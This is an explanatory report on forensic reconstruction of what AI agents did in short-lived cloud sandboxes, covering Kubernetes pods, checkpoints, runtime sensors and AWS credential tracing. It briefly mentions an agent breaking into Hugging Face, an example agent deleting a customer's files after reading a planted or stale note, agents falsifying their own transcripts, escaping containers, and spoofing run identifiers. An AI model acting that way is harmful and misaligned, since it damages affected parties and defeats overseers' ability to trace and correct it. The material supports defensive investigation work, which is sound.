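# Reconstructing what an autonomous agent did inside ephemeral cloud infrastructure

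## How agents run in the cloud and why the evidence disappears

An AI agent is an AI model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can choose actions and carry them out with software tools. It might run a command, read a file or send a request to a website. Many agents run in the cloud, on computers that their operator (the organisation that runs the agent) rents for minutes at a time. If an agent deletes the wrong data or breaks into someone else's system, investigators have to work out what it did through digital forensics, the discipline of finding and interpreting traces on computers. By then, the computers that held the traces may no longer exist. In July 2026 an agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using what Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) calls "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". The company reconstructed the intrusion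 from a log of more than 17,000 events, and OpenAI has since stated that its models carried it out during an internal test of their hacking ability.

### A run from start to finish

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to stop. In an invented example, a delivery company runs an agent that tidies up old delivery documents. Some are in the cloud storage account of a customer, a furniture shop that has given the company access. One night the agent opens a folder of invoices, reads a note there that is years out of date ("copies only, safe to remove"), and deletes 300 files.

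The run begins in the harness, the program around the model that builds its input, executes its tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts together standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of what the agent may touch, the current directory and finally the user's request. It sends these to the model provider, the company whose servers run the model. Those servers arrange the pieces into the text the model receives, and they control the content of one piece, the system message. So the delivery company can save everything it sent and still lack part of what the model received. The input it saves forms the start of the transcript, the operator's record of a run's inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and results.

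The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, a structured request containing the name of a tool, its arguments and an identifier. Here the first call is a command to list the folder. In Codex, the reply also includes a summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted version of the reasoning itself, which OpenAI's servers can decrypt. For customers who have opted for zero data retention, Bolin writes, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data. To read the reasoning from such a run, an investigator would need both the operator's saved ciphertext and OpenAI's key.

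The harness runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that operators often delete after use. In this case the sandbox is a container, a packaged process that has its own view of files and network but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with whatever else is running on the host machine. Operators with many containers often use a management system called Kubernetes to start and stop them. Its smallest unit, the pod, holds one or more containers. Other tools run as serverless functions, code that a cloud provider runs on demand on machines the customer cannot inspect.

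To reach the shop's storage account, the container needs a temporary credential, an access key or token that expires automatically, typically within minutes or hours. The cloud provider issues one and records this in the control-plane log, which covers requests to create, change or delete cloud resources and permissions. The command then runs and downloads a small helper program from a public software site, whose server logs the time and network address. It lists the folder and opens the note, and a few turns of the loop later another command deletes the invoices. These storage requests belong in the shop's own data-plane log, which covers use of the resources themselves, such as reading a stored file or calling a function.

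Some operators keep the credential out of the container. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted agent service that stores tokens for certain outside services in a vault. A proxy (a go-between server) fetches the tokens and makes the calls. Anthropic did this so that code in the sandbox could not steal them. But the outside service receives its requests from the proxy, so investigators need a log from the proxy to link a request to a particular run, and that log may not exist.

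When the command finishes, the container returns its output as text. The harness labels the text with the same identifier as the call and sends the growing conversation to the model again. One user request can trigger hundreds of these calls. Once the conversation gets too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted, and continues from there. In the later part of a long run, the model is therefore no longer working from the full earlier transcript.

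The recorded output also includes only what the command printed. If the agent deleted the invoices by running a script that printed "done", the transcript contains one tool call and the word "done". If the script came from the helper program that the agent had downloaded, the transcript may not contain the script's text.

Finally the model writes a closing message, the harness deletes the container, and within the hour the credential expires.

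### What goes with the container

A container starts from an image, which is a read-only package of files, and adds a writable layer to hold any changes the process makes. Deleting the container ends its processes, frees its memory for other uses, and discards the writable layer, including the downloaded helper program and any log the process wrote to its own disk. Deletion doesn't affect data on other machines. The shop's storage service wrote its log entries on its own computers while the container was still running, and the harness had already received the output. An investigator is left with only what passed into or out of the container and was recorded outside it.

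Anthropic's engineers encountered the same mechanism as a reliability problem. They first put the harness, the sandbox and the session log (Anthropic's name for the append-only record of a run) into a single container, so when the container failed, the session was lost. They now keep the log outside the harness and the sandbox. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* says this log of every model call, tool call and result is enough to reconstruct a whole run at any point. That is true of the traffic between model and tools, but not of what a script did inside the container between the call and the result, which is where the 300 deletions happened.

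So the records of one short run end up with five different parties.

| Holder | What it may have from the example run | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (the delivery company) | Transcript, harness logs, control-plane log of its own cloud account | The provider's part of the prompt, the model's full reasoning, anything in the deleted container that it did not export |
| Model provider | Requests and replies, for as long as it keeps them; the model itself and its version history | Effects of the tools beyond the text that came back |
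| Cloud provider | The host machines and the logging systems behind both kinds of log | The task, the prompt and the reasoning |
| Affected party (the shop) | Data-plane log of its storage, surviving files, backups | Which run deleted the files, and what led to it |
| Third-party service (the software site) | Time, network address and name of the download | Everything after the download |

### Order of volatility

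Forensic investigators have long had a rule to collect the shortest-lived evidence first. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) presents this rule to system administrators as an order of volatility. Its example for a typical machine starts with the processor's registers and cache, followed by memory and the tables of running processes and network connections, then temporary file systems, the disk, remote logs, the physical configuration and network layout, and finally archival media. It also warns against shutting a machine down before collection is complete, because much of the evidence may be lost.

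Containers disrupt this order. On a physical machine, data on disk lasts years longer than data in memory, so most investigations came to centre on the disk. In the example run, both disappear at once when the operator's own software performs a routine shutdown. Most of the remaining evidence is in remote logs, which the 2002 list ranked fifth, after the disk.

The rule also assumes that someone is there to collect the evidence. Suppose the shop notices after three weeks that its invoices are missing. Those three weeks are the detection delay, the time between an action and someone noticing that it needs investigating. The container disappeared a few minutes after the action, so no order of collection would have helped. After three weeks, the remaining evidence depends on each holder's retention period, which is how long it keeps a record before deleting it. Law and contracts partly determine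 this period, but it is often just a default setting.

For AI systems Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose a separate order with nine layers, from most to least volatile:

1. the memory of the chips running the model
2. the assembled context window, meaning the full text the model received for one reply
3. network and tool traffic in transit
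4. the working memory of the harness and the serving software
5. serving logs
6. the document stores from which a system retrieves material
7. saved tool-call records and agent memory
8. the model's weights, its trained parameters
9. the training data and its history

The first three are mostly unavailable unless someone set up recording beforehand. The last two are stable, but the model provider usually holds them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this an inversion, meaning that the evidence that could best explain an incident is often the hardest to get for the party that suffered it. They illustrate it with a made-up financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model provider can trace the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The firm that deployed the assistant can correlate prompts, logs and tool calls, but reaches only medium confidence. An outside regulator,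 who has little beyond the outputs, can show that the harm was systematic but can't tell whether the fault was in the model or its input. The provider has also updated the model by then, so the regulator is testing a later version than the one that did the damage.

The inversion seems right for questions about training but less obviously right for an agent that deletes files, where the operator's transcript may be more informative than the weights. The list also omits the sandbox's own files, which are what disappears in the delivery company's case. The order of serving logs and saved tool calls depends on each operator's retention settings and could easily be reversed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun present their workflow as a scaffold that nobody has yet evaluated on a body of real investigations.

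### The questions an investigation must answer

Whatever survives, an investigator of an agent incident has to answer the same six questions:

1. Which actions occurred?
2. Which run took them?
3. Under whose authority?
4. What input led to them?
5. What did they affect?
6. Why did the agent take them?

The shop's data-plane log records the agent's actions far better than the transcript does. The log has 300 entries, each with a file name, a time and a credential, while the transcript has only one tool call and the word "done". Two measures help compare such records. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity is the share of recorded actions with enough detail to reconstruct them. If the shop's log had 300 entries without file names, its coverage would be perfect but its fidelity would be poor. Comparing the actual log with a backup also establishes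 what the agent affected.

To connect the deletions to a run, an investigator must join records from two organisations. The shop has a credential identifier, and the delivery company's control-plane log records which role that credential was issued to. If forty agents used the same role that night, the investigator still needs to tie the credential to one run, using an identifier that the harness saved or, failing that, by matching times. Matching times is risky because clocks differ, which is why Brezinski and Killalea tell collectors to note each machine's offset from universal time. Researchers sometimes build the joined account as a provenance graph, which links processes, files and connections by which influenced which.

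Whether an agent had authority to act depends on both its permissions and its instructions. The logs contain the role and its permissions, but finding out whether anyone asked for the invoices to be removed requires the instructions in the transcript. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, a forensic study of the open-source assistant OpenClaw, suggest sorting each action into one of four classes: the user directly instructed it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent initiated it on its own, or the evidence is inconclusive. Removing the invoices would probably fall into the second class, but an investigator could not establish that from a storage log.

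The storage log also omits the agent's input. If an attacker had planted the note in the folder to make the agent destroy the invoices, a technique called prompt injection, the log would be identical, showing a valid credential, permitted requests and 300 deletions. The main warning in *When the AI lies to its own logs*, a practitioner's essay from May 2026, is that companies keep their access and network logs but discard the prompts and retrieved documents that would explain a harmful action. The essay reasons from how such systems work and doesn't measure how often this happens, though the example makes the mechanism clear. It also warns that the transcript may be unreliable, because an agent that can write to its own log can falsify it. An investigator would therefore want to check the shop's log and the operator's transcript against each other.

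The evidence is weakest on why the agent acted. Gruber and Hilgert separate the factual record of what an agent did and when from the attribution of causes, which they treat as interpretation of evidence already in hand. They say attribution is limited because the reasoning in a transcript is only partial, the exact context window does not survive in OpenClaw, and the model's choices vary. Since the same input can lead to different actions, even a complete set of inputs cannot guarantee a unique explanation. To account for this variation, investigators can re-run the agent in a rebuilt setting to learn how often, and under what conditions, it repeats an action. If the delivery company's agent deletes the folder in nine re-runs out of ten with the note present and in none without it, the note was very likely the cause. To try this, the company would need the note, the prompt and the same version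 of the model.

### How this differs from a seized computer

An investigator who seizes a computer has the physical machine. Brezinski and Killalea advise making a bit-level copy of its storage, then a second copy for analysis so that the first stays untouched. A bit-level copy includes data that nobody meant to keep, such as the remains of deleted files, and an examiner can search it again if new questions come up later.

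Logs contain only the kinds of events that someone chose in advance to record. If the shop had never switched on logging for its storage, the deletions would have left no entry, so a missing entry is weak evidence that nothing happened. The investigator also has to request the records from up to five organisations, which may be in different countries and have their own reasons to respond slowly.

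Many of these problems predate agents. In 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a catalogue of 62 challenges in cloud forensics (IR 8006). *NIST Cloud Computing Forensic Reference Architecture* (SP 800-201; Herman, Iorga and colleagues, 2024) summarises them in nine categories: architecture, data collection, analysis, anti-forensics, first response, role management, law, standards and training. Several of the challenges apply to the delivery company's case. Investigators struggle to locate and collect volatile data, and cannot copy every relevant artifact in a cloud. They have to correlate traces across providers and synchronise the timestamps. They depend on the cloud provider's cooperation, competence and honesty. They also have to reach one customer's data without exposing another's, which makes it hard to copy a host machine that many customers share.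 NIST also lists the difficulty of linking a cloud credential to the physical person behind it. Agents add the difficulty of linking the credential to a particular run. None of the nine categories covers a model's prompts or reasoning, so the catalogue is more useful for establishing what happened than for explaining why.

SP 800-201 turns the catalogue into a design method. Its working group took 347 functions of a cloud system, such as authorising users, and judged whether overcoming each challenge would make each function easier to investigate. This produced 21,514 yes-or-no answers, which the group invites users to change for their own systems. The aim is what NIST (2024) calls forensic readiness, the ability to collect evidence quickly and at little cost because someone has already dealt with the known obstacles. In one of the document's examples, an attacker deletes log entries to hide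 what happened. A customer who knows of this risk can add a validator that checks log files against digitally signed digests. The validator would expose tampering with the shop's storage log, but it wouldn't help investigators reconstruct what the script in the container did, because nobody had logged its actions.

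## A deleted Kubernetes pod: what the node and the cluster still hold

Suppose the delivery company gives each of its agents a fresh pod to work in. At 10:00 p.m. the harness, which runs on a different machine, requests a pod called tidy-41 from Kubernetes. The pod's main process only waits, and the harness sends shell commands into the container as the model generates them. At 10:01 the agent downloads a script from an outside server and runs it. At 10:03 the script uploads a file to the same server, and at 10:04 the harness deletes the pod. Someone later needs to know which commands ran, what the script did and what was in the upload.

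The pod ran on a node, one of the machines in the cluster. A program on the node called the kubelet starts and stops containers through a container runtime, usually containerd or CRI-O. The harness sent its requests to create and delete the pod to the API server, which handles every change to the cluster. The table shows what an investigator can expect to find in these two places if the node keeps running and the company uses Kubernetes' default settings, except that it has turned on the API server's audit log and keeps it for 30 days. The last two rows depend on tools or actions that the defaults don't include.

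| Source | After 30 minutes | After two hours | After two days | After 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container's memory and writable layer | Gone, except perhaps fragments | Fewer fragments | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| Container log on the node | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Image layers | Present | Present | Present unless the disk has filled up | Perhaps only in the company's image registry |
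| Kubelet and runtime logs | Pod's name and identifier, start and stop times | Same | Probably the same | Probably gone |
| Kubernetes events | Node, image, start and stop | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| API server audit log | Who created the pod, sent commands into it and deleted it | Same | Same | Gone |
| Runtime sensor, if installed | Programs started, files opened, connections made | Same | Same | Depends on the retention period |
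| Checkpoint, if someone took one before 10:04 | Memory and changed files | Same | Same | Depends on the retention period |

### What the node keeps

The downloaded script went into the container's writable layer, which the kubelet soon deletes. Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* says that the kubelet checks for unused containers every minute and removes those of a deleted pod once they pass a minimum age that administrators can set. According to LinkinStar's (2024) reading of the kubelet's source code in *《一起读 kubernetes 源码》原来 k8s 也有 GC*, each pass removes containers, then what is left of their pods, then the pods' log directories. The runtime's record of the container, with its image and exit code, is also deleted. An investigator who lists the node's files a few minutes after 10:04 will probably find neither the script nor the log.

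In OpenShift, Red Hat's edition of Kubernetes, the node keeps a stopped container until someone deletes its pod or the disk runs short, according to Red Hat's *Freeing node resources using garbage collection*. If the harness had let tidy-41 stop and deleted it a day later, the investigator could have copied the script off the node the next morning, though the memory would still be gone. Delaying deletion is probably the easiest improvement an operator can make.

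Fragments may also survive deletion, because an operating system normally marks disk blocks and memory as free without wiping them immediately. *A Forensic Study of Artifact Persistence in Containerd-Based Kubernetes Workloads* (Alharbi, 2026), a research paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, examines what investigators can recover after a containerd container terminates. Alharbi tested seven ways of terminating a container, grouped into five categories, and simulated attacks in the style of TeamTNT, a group known for breaking into container platforms. A purpose-built tool, k8fc.sh, collected what the system could still list. Alharbi also took two memory images for each test and searched the disk for strings, which can find text whose file no longer exists.

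Varying the method of termination is a sensible design because Kubernetes' cleanup depends on how a container ends. When a container restarts, the kubelet keeps one terminated container and its logs by default. The harness deleted tidy-41 outright, and fragments left in the node's free disk space are unlikely to reveal much about it. The investigator has to know a string to search for, such as the outside server's address, and a match may lack a file name, a time or any link to a particular pod. New pods on the node also overwrite the free space.

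Image layers last much longer. The kubelet checks for unused images every five minutes but normally deletes them only when disk usage passes a threshold, which LinkinStar gives as 85% by default. It deletes the least recently used images first. Administrators can also set a maximum age for unused images. An investigator can learn from the image which tools the agent had available, such as Python, but the image doesn't record anything the agent did.

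The container log would have been empty even if it had survived. Kubernetes' *Logging Architecture* explains that the runtime captures whatever a container's program writes to standard output and standard error, the two text streams that Linux programs normally print to. The output of a command sent into a running container goes back to the sender instead. In tidy-41, the main process printed nothing and the commands' output went to the harness, so the transcript may be the only copy of that output.

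Even when a container prints something useful, log rotation and pod deletion limit how much of it survives. By default, the kubelet starts a new log file when the current one reaches 10 MiB and keeps five files per container. Some distributions change this. Gardener, a system for running many clusters, documents a default of 100M. The usual command for reading logs, `kubectl logs`, returns only the newest file, so a responder who uses only that command may miss four fifths of what is on the disk. For a pod that runs for only four minutes, deletion generally matters more than rotation. Google Cloud's *About GKE logs* states that in GKE, Google's hosted Kubernetes, container logs are removed when their pod is.

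Most operators therefore copy logs elsewhere. Kubernetes has no central log storage, but GKE by default installs a program on every node to copy them. A copied log can only include what a program printed, and Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot missing logs in GKE* lists programs that never write to standard output or standard error among the causes of missing entries. It also warns that buffered output can appear late. If the harness kills a container before the program empties its buffer, that output may never appear.

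The kubelet and the runtime write logs, which go to the system journal on most Linux nodes. These entries can outlast the pod and help establish times and identifiers. Neagoe (2022) complained in *Bug 2080253* that errors about deleted pods kept filling a node's log. Each error contained the path of a log directory that no longer existed, and the path included the pod's namespace (a named division of the cluster), name and unique identifier. An investigator could have used these errors to show that the pod had run on that node.

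### What the cluster keeps

Kubernetes components also publish events, which are short notices such as that a pod has started or failed to pull its image. Platform9's *Kubernetes Event Disappears After 60mins* explains that events last one hour by default, to limit the load on the cluster's database. Administrators can extend this period with an API server setting. Google Cloud states the same one-hour limit for events inside GKE, but it also copies them to its central logging service.

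After 30 minutes, the events for tidy-41 would still include the name of its node. Kubernetes has deleted the pod's own entry, so without the node's name the investigator would have to search every node's journal, which is a lot of work in a cluster of several hundred nodes.

The audit log separately records requests to the API server. It is off by default, according to Tenable's *CIS Kubernetes v1.9.0 Level 1 Master.audit*, a configuration check based on the Center for Internet Security's hardening benchmark. The check recommends keeping the log for at least 30 days. Turning the log on requires a policy, which is a list of rules about what to log. Under Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*, the first rule that matches a request sets its logging level, and a request that matches no rule gets the level None. Google Cloud's *Audit policy* defines the four levels as follows;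 this report adds the consequences for tidy-41.

| Level | What the log includes | What it adds for tidy-41 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Metadata | The requester, time and resource, without contents | The account that created and deleted the pod, and when |
| Request | Also the body of the request | The pod's specification: image, settings, attached storage |
| RequestResponse | Also the body of the reply | The specification as the server accepted it, including values it filled in |

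Whether the audit log includes the agent's commands depends on how the harness delivered them. If it sent each one through the API server's exec function, the command is part of the request URL, which the native audit format keeps even at the Metadata level. If the harness opened one shell and typed everything into it, the log records only the request that opened the shell. Some harnesses send commands directly to a small server inside the pod, so the audit log contains none of them.

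Kubernetes stores passwords and keys as objects called secrets, and a log kept at the highest level will contain any secret that a program read, because it includes full replies. To avoid this, an operator might reasonably use the Request level for changes to pods and the Metadata level for secrets.

Even a broad audit policy leaves out most of the incident, because the download, the script and the upload never went through the API server. The harness may also use the logged account for all of its agents, so matching that account to a run needs the same care as matching a temporary credential.

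### Sensors that watch the kernel

To record what happened inside tidy-41, the company would have needed a runtime sensor on the node. To start another program, open a file or connect to a server, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Ordinary containers on a node share its kernel, so one sensor can watch the system calls from all of them. Falco and Tetragon are well-known open-source examples of such sensors. They can send their records to another machine within seconds, so the records are still available if the pod and the node are later deleted.

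For tidy-41, a sensor could record the download command with its full web address, the start of the script, the file the script opened, and the address it connected to. This mostly establishes which commands ran, but not the text of the script or the contents of the upload, because a sensor of this kind normally records that a program read or sent data without keeping the data. An investigator could infer that the script uploaded the file it opened, but a script that opened six files and uploaded part of one would produce nearly the same record. Provenance graphs, which researchers build from this stream of system calls, can help narrow down what was uploaded.

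Elastic, which sells such a sensor, tested it on a scenario modelled on TeamPCP, a ransomware operation. The attacker runs commands in a container, checks whether the container is part of a Kubernetes cluster, sets up persistent access and spreads to other machines. Elastic reports that the sensor's records and ready-made rules reveal each stage. Elastic was testing its own product on a scenario it chose, so the test is better evidence of what such a sensor can record than of how much it misses. Elie, in a student project at the National College of Ireland, also used runtime events and Kubernetes metadata to investigate containers on Microsoft Azure.

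Coverage depends heavily on configuration. Falco normally records an action only when it matches a rule, and people write those rules to catch intruders. An agent with valid permission to delete old files may trigger none of them. Recording every program start avoids this problem but produces far more data. It also misses some commands, such as changing directory, that run inside the shell without starting a new program.

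### Copying a container while it runs

A checkpoint preserves what the other sources lack, namely memory and files. Kubernetes' *Kubelet Checkpoint API* lists the feature as beta, enabled by default since version 1.30. It works like this:

1. An administrator, or a program with similar rights, sends a request to the kubelet on the pod's node, giving the namespace, pod and container.
2. The kubelet asks the container runtime for a checkpoint, and the runtime calls CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace), a Linux tool that saves and restores processes.
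3. CRIU freezes the container's processes and writes their memory to disk, along with the process tree and the details of open files and network connections.
4. The runtime adds every file that differs from the image, plus the container's configuration, and packs all of this into one archive on the node.
5. The processes continue from the point where they stopped.

The container pauses but doesn't shut down. In the example in Kubernetes' *Forensic container analysis* (2023), the pause lasted about 0.12 seconds and the archive's main contents came to 8.6 MiB. The example uses a small web program that creates a file on request and holds a random key in memory. The unpacked archive contained the new file and the program's access log. CRIU's companion tool listed three processes by name. A plain text search of the saved memory found the key, and a debugger recovered the full command line of the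 main process.

The archive is also a security risk because it is so easy to search. Anyone who can open it can read every password and token that was in memory, and for an agent's pod these may include a working credential.

*KEP-2008*, the Kubernetes design document for container checkpointing, suggests restoring the checkpointed copy in an isolated setting and watching what it does, so that an attacker connected to the original notices nothing. A restored container resumes from the point where CRIU froze it, so an investigator who restored tidy-41 from a checkpoint taken at 10:02 would have to cut it off from the network first, or the copy might repeat the upload. Often the checkpoint can be examined without restoring it. Sysdig, a security company, examined a checkpoint of an infected container and found a malicious process posing as a standard Linux service, its connection to a command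 server, and messages in memory between the program and other infected machines.

The design document also describes the limits of checkpointing. Kubernetes checkpoints one container at a time, so the others in the pod keep running and may change shared files. Containers that use a graphics processor can fail to checkpoint, because CRIU needs a separate plug-in for each type of device. The default timeout is two minutes, half of tidy-41's lifetime, although a small container needs far less. Too many archives can fill the node's disk.

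Above all, the pod must still exist, because after 10:04 the request returns "404 Not Found". Nobody alerted by phone will log in to the right node within four minutes, so in practice a program has to make the request, either in response to a sensor's alert or as a routine step before each deletion. A routine checkpoint at 10:04 would have captured the downloaded script, unless the agent had already removed it, but not the memory of commands that had finished by then.

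### A chain of copies

*Forensic Analysis of Container Snapshot Chains for Post-Event Reconstruction* (Stoyanov, Goldoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that addresses this last problem by taking checkpoints every few seconds. The first checkpoint saves all of the memory, and later ones save only the pages that have changed, which the Linux kernel can track. Each snapshot includes a cryptographic hash of the one before it, so later tampering breaks the chain. The analysis finds events by comparing consecutive snapshots. For example, a process that is absent from one snapshot and present in the next must have started between the two.

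They tested this on a two-node cluster with attacks whose true timeline they had recorded separately. In one attack, which closely resembles the tidy-41 case, a web program passes a visitor's input to a shell, and the attacker uses this to connect the container to an outside machine and run commands from there. Three snapshots taken two seconds apart contain, in order, the injected command line, the shell that the connection opened, and a command listing every file in the container.

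In a harder test, a scheduled task ran a Python program that existed only in memory. The program read data from the memory of an NGINX web server in the same container, sent it out over the network, and exited without writing a file. The system took 19 snapshots in 43 seconds. Stoyanov and colleagues recovered the decoded program, the destination address and the transmitted data from these snapshots. None of this evidence appeared in the container's logs or file system. For tidy-41, evidence like this would answer the questions that a sensor leaves open.

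Storage is manageable for short runs. With a snapshot every three seconds, the chain grows by about 663 MB an hour for a small web application and 18 GB an hour for NGINX, or roughly 44 MB and 1.2 GB over four minutes. An operator with thousands of pods a day would still have to decide which chains to keep.

The pauses are a bigger obstacle than the paper's description of "minimal performance overhead" suggests. CRIU halts the processes in under 9 milliseconds, but they stay halted while it makes the copy, which takes about 0.24 seconds for the small application and 1.2 seconds for NGINX. Saving only the changed pages shrank the NGINX snapshots from 217 MB to 15 MB but shortened the pause by only about 6%. With a snapshot every three seconds, NGINX would be paused around 40% of the time. A busy website could not tolerate that, but an agent's sandbox might, since it spends much of its time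 waiting for the model's next command.

Some actions will also occur between snapshots. Stoyanov and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit the intervals, and suggest randomising them. Snapshots can miss commands even when an agent isn't trying to hide them, because many shell commands finish in a few hundredths of a second. The next snapshot may still capture the files and connections those commands leave behind. The method also relies on an intact host, so investigators could no longer trust the snapshots if an agent escaped its container and took control of the node's kernel.

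In these experiments, snapshots ran at fixed intervals throughout. In the proposed production use, they would start only when an alert arrives, so the chain would contain only what was still in memory at that moment and what happened afterward. If the first alert for tidy-41 had come with the upload at 10:03, the download two minutes earlier would have left a file and perhaps some traces in memory, but no sequence of snapshots.

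### Suspending or killing a suspect pod

Suppose instead that a sensor raises an alert at 10:02, when the script is running but the upload has not begun. Deleting the pod prevents the upload but destroys the script. Leaving it running keeps the evidence for two more minutes but allows the upload. In an exercise from KubeDojo's training page *Module 6.3*, a responder makes the mistake of deleting a compromised pod immediately, and the security team then asks which processes it was running.

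A third option is to pause the container through its runtime, which requires access to the node. Pausing stops the container's processes and leaves their memory and files in place. Kubernetes has no equivalent command for a whole pod. *KEP-5823*, a Kubernetes proposal for checkpointing entire pods, focuses on faster starts and fault recovery, and leaves suspending and resuming to later proposals.

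Evidence in a paused container is easily lost. Many pods have a liveness probe, a regular check that the program still responds. A paused container fails this check, so the kubelet restarts it. The harness may also time out waiting for a reply and delete the pod, as it would after any failed task.

Pausing the pod doesn't pause the agent, because the agent's harness and model run elsewhere. When tidy-41 stops responding, the harness may request a new pod and carry on there. Responders therefore need to stop the harness, or at least remove its permission to create and delete pods, before they touch the container. They can then block the pod's network access, take a checkpoint, copy the archive to another machine and kill the pod. If the checkpoint fails, for example because the container uses a GPU, they still have the paused container to examine.

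GoLinuxCloud's *Kubernetes Incident Response and Forensics*, a tutorial that follows one fictional incident, puts containment after assigning roles, preserving the alert, collecting evidence and building a timeline. That order suits human responders, but it is too slow when an agent needs only one more minute to finish an upload. The operator would have to decide in advance which alerts justify an automatic stop, and accept that some stops will interrupt harmless runs.

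### When the node goes too

Many clusters use an autoscaler to match the number of nodes to the workload. When demand falls, the autoscaler moves any remaining pods off an underused node and deletes the machine. The administrator site support.tools lists this among the ways clusters automatically remove evidence. Agents that run in bursts make these deletions more likely, since a hundred sandboxes may need ten extra nodes for 15 minutes and none after that.

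If tidy-41's node disappears at 10:20, the only evidence left from the first four rows of the table is whatever the company had copied elsewhere and the original image in its registry. The kubelet's journal, the cached image layers and any fragments on the disk are lost. So is the checkpoint, which Kubernetes saves by default in a directory on the node. The events, the audit log and the sensor's exported records are unaffected.

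Responders who arrive in time can cordon the node, which stops Kubernetes from placing new pods there and slows the overwriting of free space. An autoscaler may still remove the node as it empties, so they also need to exempt it from scale-down, which the standard Kubernetes autoscaler allows through an annotation on the node. They then need to request a snapshot of the node's disk from the cloud provider. The snapshot preserves the journal and any checkpoint archives, but not the node's memory.

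## A serverless function with a temporary credential: following actions through the provider's logs

The investigator of the deleted pod could at least ask for access to the node. A customer who runs code as a serverless function never has access to the underlying machine, and so cannot copy its disk or checkpoint the process.

Suppose some of the delivery company's agents answer questions about invoices. To look one up, the harness starts a function called fetch-invoices on Lambda, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) serverless service. The function takes on one role in the company's AWS account, then a second role in the furniture shop's account, where the files are. One night the function reads twelve files and ends five seconds after the harness called it. A month later, the shop discovers that the files contained staff salaries and asks the delivery company which agent read them and why.

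A role in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can assume for a limited time. Assuming a role yields a temporary credential, which includes a secret key and an access key ID. The program signs its requests with the secret key, and CloudTrail, the AWS logging service, normally records the access key ID with each request. According to AWS, CloudTrail omits the secret key, so an investigator can follow a credential through the logs without being able to use it.

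### Five records of one function

If both companies had turned on every relevant log, the run would have left five kinds of record. They are simplified here, and the identifiers are invented.

| Record | Log | Time | Action | Caller (role / session name) | Key used | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Delivery company, data plane | 22:00:04 | Start fetch-invoices | agent-harness / run-88 | KEY-1 | Request ID 8c1e |
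| B | Delivery company, control plane | 22:00:04 | Assume agent-tools | Lambda itself | None | Issues KEY-2; session name fetch-invoices |
| C | Delivery company, function log | 22:00:05 to 22:00:09 | Function starts and ends | Not recorded | Not recorded | Request ID 8c1e; duration; memory used |
| D | Both companies, control plane | 22:00:06 | Assume shop-reader | agent-tools / fetch-invoices | KEY-2 | Issues KEY-3; session name invoices; shared event ID 51d0 |
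| E | Shop, data plane | 22:00:07 to 22:00:08 | Read a file (12 entries) | shop-reader / invoices | KEY-3 | File names; network address of the caller |

Record B comes from Lambda setting up the function. As AWS's *Using source function ARN to control function access behavior* explains, Lambda assumes the function's execution role, here agent-tools, and puts the resulting credential into environment variables. Any code in the function can read it there. The function's code then used that credential to assume shop-reader, which is called role chaining.

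The shop starts with record E, because the file names are what it knows. From there the two companies can work backwards:

1. The shop searches its control-plane log for the request that issued KEY-3 and finds its copy of record D.
2. That copy identifies the delivery company's account and the calling role, but doesn't include KEY-2. It does have the shared event ID, 51d0, which AWS writes into both accounts' copies. The delivery company uses this ID to find its own copy, which includes KEY-2.
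3. The delivery company searches for the request that issued KEY-2 and finds record B, where Lambda assumed agent-tools for fetch-invoices.
4. In the function's log it looks for an execution that was under way at 22:00:06, and finds record C with request ID 8c1e.
5. The same request ID is in record A, where the caller's session name is run-88. The company opens the transcript of run-88 and reads the tool call, the user's question and whatever the function returned.

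Step 3 is sometimes unnecessary. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, the part of a record that describes the caller can include the Lambda function to which AWS issued the credential, the time of issue, and the role behind the session.

Step 4 is the least reliable. Lambda often keeps a function's environment for a while and reuses it, with the same credential, for the next call. Several runs may therefore have used KEY-2, and only the time links record D to one of them. CloudTrail gives times to the second, and AWS warns that entries in its log files don't appear in any specific order. If two environments ran fetch-invoices at once, KEY-2 would identify the right one only if the function had printed its key ID next to its request ID. That takes one line of code, but few developers would think to add it.

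### Carrying the run's name through the chain

AWS's source identity field can replace most of this work. A caller sets it when assuming a role, and CloudTrail then includes it in the record of every request in that session. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* states that nobody can change the value during the session, and that it persists when the caller uses the session to assume another role. If fetch-invoices had set it to run-88 when assuming shop-reader, the shop would have found run-88 in all twelve entries of record E and could have named the run in its first message to the delivery company.

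In *Keep track of AWS user activity with SourceIdentity attribute*, Griggs demonstrates this with a test user who sets the source identity to "followMe", assumes two roles in turn and makes a harmless request. The second request to assume a role didn't include the source identity, but the value appeared in the response section of its record and again in the record of the final request. Griggs therefore advises searching the response rather than the request. Before this field existed, defenders had to follow access keys from role to role, as in the five steps above. Griggs says that this can work but that attackers know ways to break the trail.

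If the harness set a source identity on its own session, the value would stop at record A, because Lambda begins a new session when it assumes the execution role. The harness therefore has to send the run's identifier to the function as part of its input, and the function has to set it as the source identity in the call logged as record D. The delivery company must allow this in the permissions of agent-tools, and the shop must allow it in the policy that controls who may assume shop-reader. The value can be up to 64 characters long, which is enough for most run identifiers.

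AWS does not check that the value is true, so an agent that can run its own code inside the function can enter the name of a different run. It is safer for the harness to assume shop-reader itself, setting the source identity as it does so, and pass only the resulting credential to the function. The agent's code then cannot change the name on that session.

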